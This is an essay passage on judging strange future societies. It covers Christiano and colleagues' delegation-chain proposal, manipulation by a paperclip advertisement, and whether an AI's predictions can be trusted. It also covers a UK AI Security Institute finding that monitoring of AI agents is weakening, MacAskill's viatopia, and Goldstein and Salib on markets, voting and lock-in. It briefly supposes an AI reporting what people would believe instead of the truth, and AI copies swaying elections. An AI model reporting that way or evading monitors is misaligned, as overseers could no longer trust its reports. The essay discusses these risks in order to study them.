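Suppose evaluators give a familiar future 6 out of 10 and a transformed one 4, based on what they understand. The inhabitants would give their own worlds 7 and 9. The two groups may use the scale differently, but this example ignores that problem. If the inhabitants' scores get a weight of *h* and the evaluators' scores get 1 − *h*, the familiar future scores 6 + *h* and the transformed one 4 + 5*h*. The transformed future scores higher once *h* exceeds one-half. Evaluators may raise *h* as a world gets stranger, even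 though that is when they are least able to detect manipulation.

Short steps help to prevent this. A person in 2039 can understand most of what happens in 2040, so she doesn't have to rely on what its inhabitants say, whereas someone in 2026 might. Christiano and colleagues suggest that two AI systems could also debate which successor deserves more trust, supporting their claims with facts that people can understand. But short steps don't help when a good changes people all at once, as becoming a vampire would, because there is nobody partway through the change to consult.

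### A paperclip advertisement and a change in the air

Even careful judges who ignored the inhabitants' opinions could miss some manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person watching a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants to fill the world with paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes himself to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

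The proposed defence can be used without understanding how the advertisement worked. Beforehand, the person had no strong preference among the many advertisements he could have watched, so the AI can compare the versions of him who watched each one. If 999 out of 1,000 dislike the idea of a world full of paperclips and one loves it, the AI should go with the 999. Such manipulation takes careful planning, so it should affect only a few of the futures that looked equally good in advance.

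The defence fails if manipulation is common. If the same marketer made most of the advertisements, most versions of the viewer would love paperclips. Christiano and colleagues would then also consider what the marketer might have done instead. But they are unsure whether an AI could answer questions about what might have happened, and think this may remain an open problem even if the AI reported everything else honestly.

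The unusual opinion can also be the right one. Suppose people are adapted to one mixture of air, and most other mixtures would drive them mad, but too gradually for an observer to notice anything wrong. An AI that compared people across many possible atmospheres would find that most were mad, and the rule that protected the viewer from the advertisement would lead it to side with that majority.

In this case, Christiano and colleagues would let the AI override the majority when one situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived. The AI could keep the old atmosphere as a precaution, or introduce changes slowly, without knowing why a different one causes madness. They don't want the AI to favour whatever would happen by default, because that may include manipulation by someone else.

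Both rules could count against a good that people have to learn to appreciate. Suppose that only one in 1,000 possible music teachers could have taught Rothschild to love symphonies. The versions of him taught by the other 999 would find this enthusiasm odd, and a house full of recordings would not resemble the conditions in which people had always lived. By these rules alone, his love of recordings would look much like the viewer's love of paperclips. An evaluator would also have to consider how each man acquired his new taste, including whether he knew what his teacher was trying to do and could have stopped the lessons.

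### Whether the AI's reports can be trusted

The proposal depends on an AI that reports its predictions honestly. Engineers can train it only on questions whose answers people can check. On those questions, an AI that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people most need honesty. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

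The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, addresses a closely related problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It concludes that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended. Developers therefore rely partly on monitors, often other AI systems that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. The Institute's tests indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

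The chain needs an AI that reports its predictions truthfully, which these tests don't directly measure because they are about catching an agent's bad behaviour. The results are still discouraging, because people would have little chance of checking what an AI said about hundreds of successive future judges. People could rely less on such predictions by living through each step before choosing the next. Institutions would then have to do much of the work that the proposal gives to an AI.

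### Why very good futures may be hard to reach

A great deal may be lost if later institutions choose badly. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future can avoid catastrophe and still be far worse than it could have been. In his example, which uses numbers close to his own views, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe, and the future would then be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 20 percent of that tenth, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 80 percent of the missing nine-tenths, or 72 percent.

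In an essay in the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A large, close island would be easier to reach, but they argue that this one is small. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "near-best" if it has at least 90 percent. People asked to picture utopia might describe a society like ours without its worst faults and with plenty of what they already want. MacAskill thinks such a society could be much closer in value to the present world than to the best feasible future.

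Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether a future's value might come from multiplying several factors together. If there were ten factors and a future achieved 80 percent on each, it would have only about 11 percent of the maximum value. A future that did perfectly on nine and got zero on the tenth would be worth nothing. But if value came from adding the factors up, these futures would have 80 and 90 percent of the maximum. How few futures come close to the best possible therefore depends heavily on a theory of value that people have not agreed on.

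Trammell's example of a society with only horses supports the idea that people could miss a lot without knowing it, but it doesn't give us a figure such as one-tenth. MacAskill himself says that people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best futures would be like. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a lock can reasonably expect most combinations to fail, but she would need to know something about the lock to say how many will work.

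### A long reflection or a better starting point

Because nobody knows what the best future looks like, MacAskill suggests aiming for viatopia rather than for a particular future. Viatopia is a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a society would probably face a very low risk of catastrophe and make its major decisions thoughtfully. People with different moral views could flourish in it, and many possible futures would remain open.

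He describes the "long reflection", an idea he and the philosopher Toby Ord have both discussed, as one form viatopia might take. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend perhaps many centuries debating what a good life is before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in its values or spreading to other stars. The long reflection is like the delegation chain on the scale of a whole civilisation, except that people live through it instead of having an AI predict its outcome.

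In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib worry that these proposals sound liberal but might require illiberal policies. At 3 percent growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. A society that wanted two centuries to prepare for such changes would have to prevent them in the meantime, perhaps by banning AI development or space settlement. They ask how the long reflection would differ, if growth can continue, from the debates that liberal societies have had for centuries.

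A supporter could reply that only irreversible steps have to wait. This allows a good deal of growth, but someone still has to decide which steps are irreversible. A new good that changes what everyone wants may be hard to reverse even if the law allows people to give it up.

Stopping new goods would create another problem, because people often learn what a good is worth by using it. The Golden Horde's philosophers could have reflected for a thousand years without learning what a phone was like. Keeping new goods out would protect people's present values but deprive them of evidence about other values.

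A superintelligent AI might carry out the reflection much faster. Goldstein and Salib imagine one that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If people rejected its conclusions, somebody would have to either force them to obey or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, and it might fail to persuade them. More time to think would not remove their disagreement with the AI.

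Goldstein and Salib's objection to viatopia concerns a more formal definition that MacAskill gave in 2026, under which a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. They imagine a small group with good morals who might seize power. The group would have a 20 percent chance of creating a society worth 50 percent of the maximum, and would otherwise achieve nothing. Preserving markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45 percent. The seizure is worth only 10 percent on average, but it is the only plan with a chance of reaching the threshold.

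The example is a good reason not to maximise the chance of passing a threshold, but it isn't an objection to using viatopia only to describe a promising society. The seizure is also hard to reconcile with MacAskill's emphasis on keeping many moral views and possible futures open.

### Asking the market

Goldstein and Salib want to keep markets, with democratic governments to correct market failures, because they think these institutions will produce the most value on average. They point out that people in the nineteenth century could not have imagined a coal miner's descendants working as ultrasound technicians, yet liberal institutions managed the change without anyone planning it. This is encouraging, but ultrasound serves an old goal, health, and the same institutions took decades to deal with leaded petrol.

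The argument for markets draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that much of people's knowledge is tacit, or hard to put into words. Markets reveal this knowledge by offering people real choices at real prices. On a stronger version of this view, some of the information does not exist until people face the choice. That fits new goods well. Rothschild, for example, had no opinion of web search because it did not exist in his lifetime, but he would have formed one if someone had sold it to him.

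When a good changes its buyers, however, its market value depends on when they are asked to pay. Suppose people would pay $5 a month for an experience they have never tried. A company gives it to them free for three months, after which they would pay $40. They may have discovered how much they enjoy it or become dependent on it, and the company's sales figures would be the same in either case.

Economists' main theorems about the efficiency of markets don't solve this problem. According to these theorems, under ideal conditions nobody can gain from a change to the market's allocation unless someone else loses. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a gain here means getting more of what one prefers, which need not mean more pleasure. The theorems also take people's preferences as given, so they provide no basis for choosing between the tastes people had before the free trial and the ones they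 had afterwards.

Competition may even reward the change that serves people less. Suppose one firm charges $10 a month for lessons in a new art, and its customers leave happily after six months because they can now enjoy the art on their own. Another firm charges the same for an experience that people find hard to give up, and its customers stay for five years. The first firm earns $60 per customer and the second earns $600. Investors would have good reason to prefer the second firm, even if the lessons did more for people.

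Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining much easier, which could help people whose choices affect one another. For example, the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok might use AI agents to arrange it. But a buyer cannot bargain with her later self, who may be glad of the purchase or regret it.

Since even von Weizsäcker's theorem doesn't guarantee that a series of approved purchases makes people better off, an evaluator needs other evidence. She could look at whether people pay for help to give up a good. Many smokers buy products to help them quit, but few people pay for help to stop listening to symphonies. She could also ask former users what they think of the good after their habits have faded, and whether they would want it for their children. Much of this evidence becomes available only after many people have changed.

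### Asking voters

Democracy offers a chance of recovery even when people can't predict which policy will work. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters only need to recognise that things are going badly and remove the government. This could matter a lot over a long chain of decisions, as the drift table shows.

Voters can correct a mistake only if they notice it. They usually notice hunger or unemployment. They may not notice a harm with a hidden cause, and they cannot vote against the absence of a good they have never imagined. If a new good has changed what they care about, they may approve of a result that earlier voters would have called a disaster. Elections will therefore probably correct failures to meet old goals more reliably than mistakes about new ones.

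A government or company might also change the result by creating voters. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI systems may be cheap to copy and easy to give particular opinions. If each one had a vote, people with enough computing power could decide an election by making copies that share their views. They consider limiting the AI share of the total vote, restricting how fast AIs can reproduce, or requiring random variation in the political views of new ones. Any plan that lets later inhabitants judge the worth of their future has the same weakness, because whoever creates the inhabitants can choose who judges it.

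### Trials and the right to leave

Before everyone adopts a new way of life, a society could try it on a small scale. Suppose a change has a 60 percent chance of making society better by 10 units and a 40 percent chance of making it worse by 10. Adopting it immediately is worth 2 units on average. A trial loses 1 unit through delay but lets people reject the change if they find it is bad. Assume they never reject a good change by mistake.

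| What people do | Average value |
|---|---|
| Adopt the change immediately | 2 |
| Run a trial that detects every bad outcome | 5 |
| Run a trial that detects half of bad outcomes | 3 |
| Run a trial that detects no bad outcomes | 1 |

With these numbers, the trial is worthwhile only if it detects more than a quarter of bad outcomes. It will fail if the change makes most volunteers approve of their new lives whatever those lives are like. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking some volunteers to stop for a year and then compare the two ways of living. People who never took part could look at the same evidence, much like the outside judges that Christiano and colleagues propose.

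Such a trial could work for a digital service, because people can stop using it. It is less useful for a new sense that surgeons can't safely remove. A trial that begins at birth is never fully reversible for the child, because no one can relive their childhood without the good.

A right to leave gives everyone some of the protection of a reversible trial. It also provides evidence about how well a way of life serves people, since one that they can easily leave but seldom do probably serves them better than one that is very hard to leave. But the right has little value if leaving means losing a job, a home and all one's friends. A low departure rate also doesn't prove that the life is good, because people may stay only because the good has taken away their desire for anything else.

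People who adopt a new way of life also need to be able to return to the old one. They can do so if only a thousand people have switched, but if nearly everyone has, the old schools, jobs and communities may no longer exist. A government could support some communities that chose to live without the new good. People who changed their minds could join them, and members of these communities could judge the change with firsthand knowledge of the old life. But children there might miss something wonderful because their parents chose to keep the old life going for comparison.

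### Keeping the choice open

Trials and exits can't help later people if earlier people have already locked in the result. Goldstein and Salib report that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make it much easier to preserve a set of values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib object that this argument relies on a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power. No institution in history has had such power, and democracies use elections, divided government and individual rights to prevent it.

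If their reply is right, the risk depends largely on institutions, but it could still be large. They consider the case where advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies, but it might emerge elsewhere or be used to weaken democratic checks on power. A society could also become locked in without a dominant institution. If everyone freely bought a good that removed their interest in alternatives, few people would want to change course, even though no one had seized power.

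Goldstein and Salib also suggest that lock-in may matter less than people fear, since markets can satisfy people's preferences even if their values never improve. They accept that it could matter more if a good life requires things such as art or friendship, whether or not people prefer them. Lock-in could also matter on their own view if new goods would satisfy preferences people have not yet formed, because a society that perfectly served its fixed tastes could still never find out what else its people might have enjoyed.

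MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. For example, a law that permits an irreversible enhancement could expire after twenty years unless parliament renews it. Opponents would then not need a majority to reopen the question. But if most people had taken the enhancement by then, the vote would come too late to restore the old choice. The law would protect that choice better if it also limited how many people could take the enhancement before the vote.

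Some rules may have to be hard to change so that other choices stay open. Goldstein and Salib think many of the rules on AI voting would need constitutional protection, because a temporary majority could otherwise use AI voters to make itself permanent. People today would have to write these rules before knowing what kinds of minds or ways of living the rules would need to accommodate.
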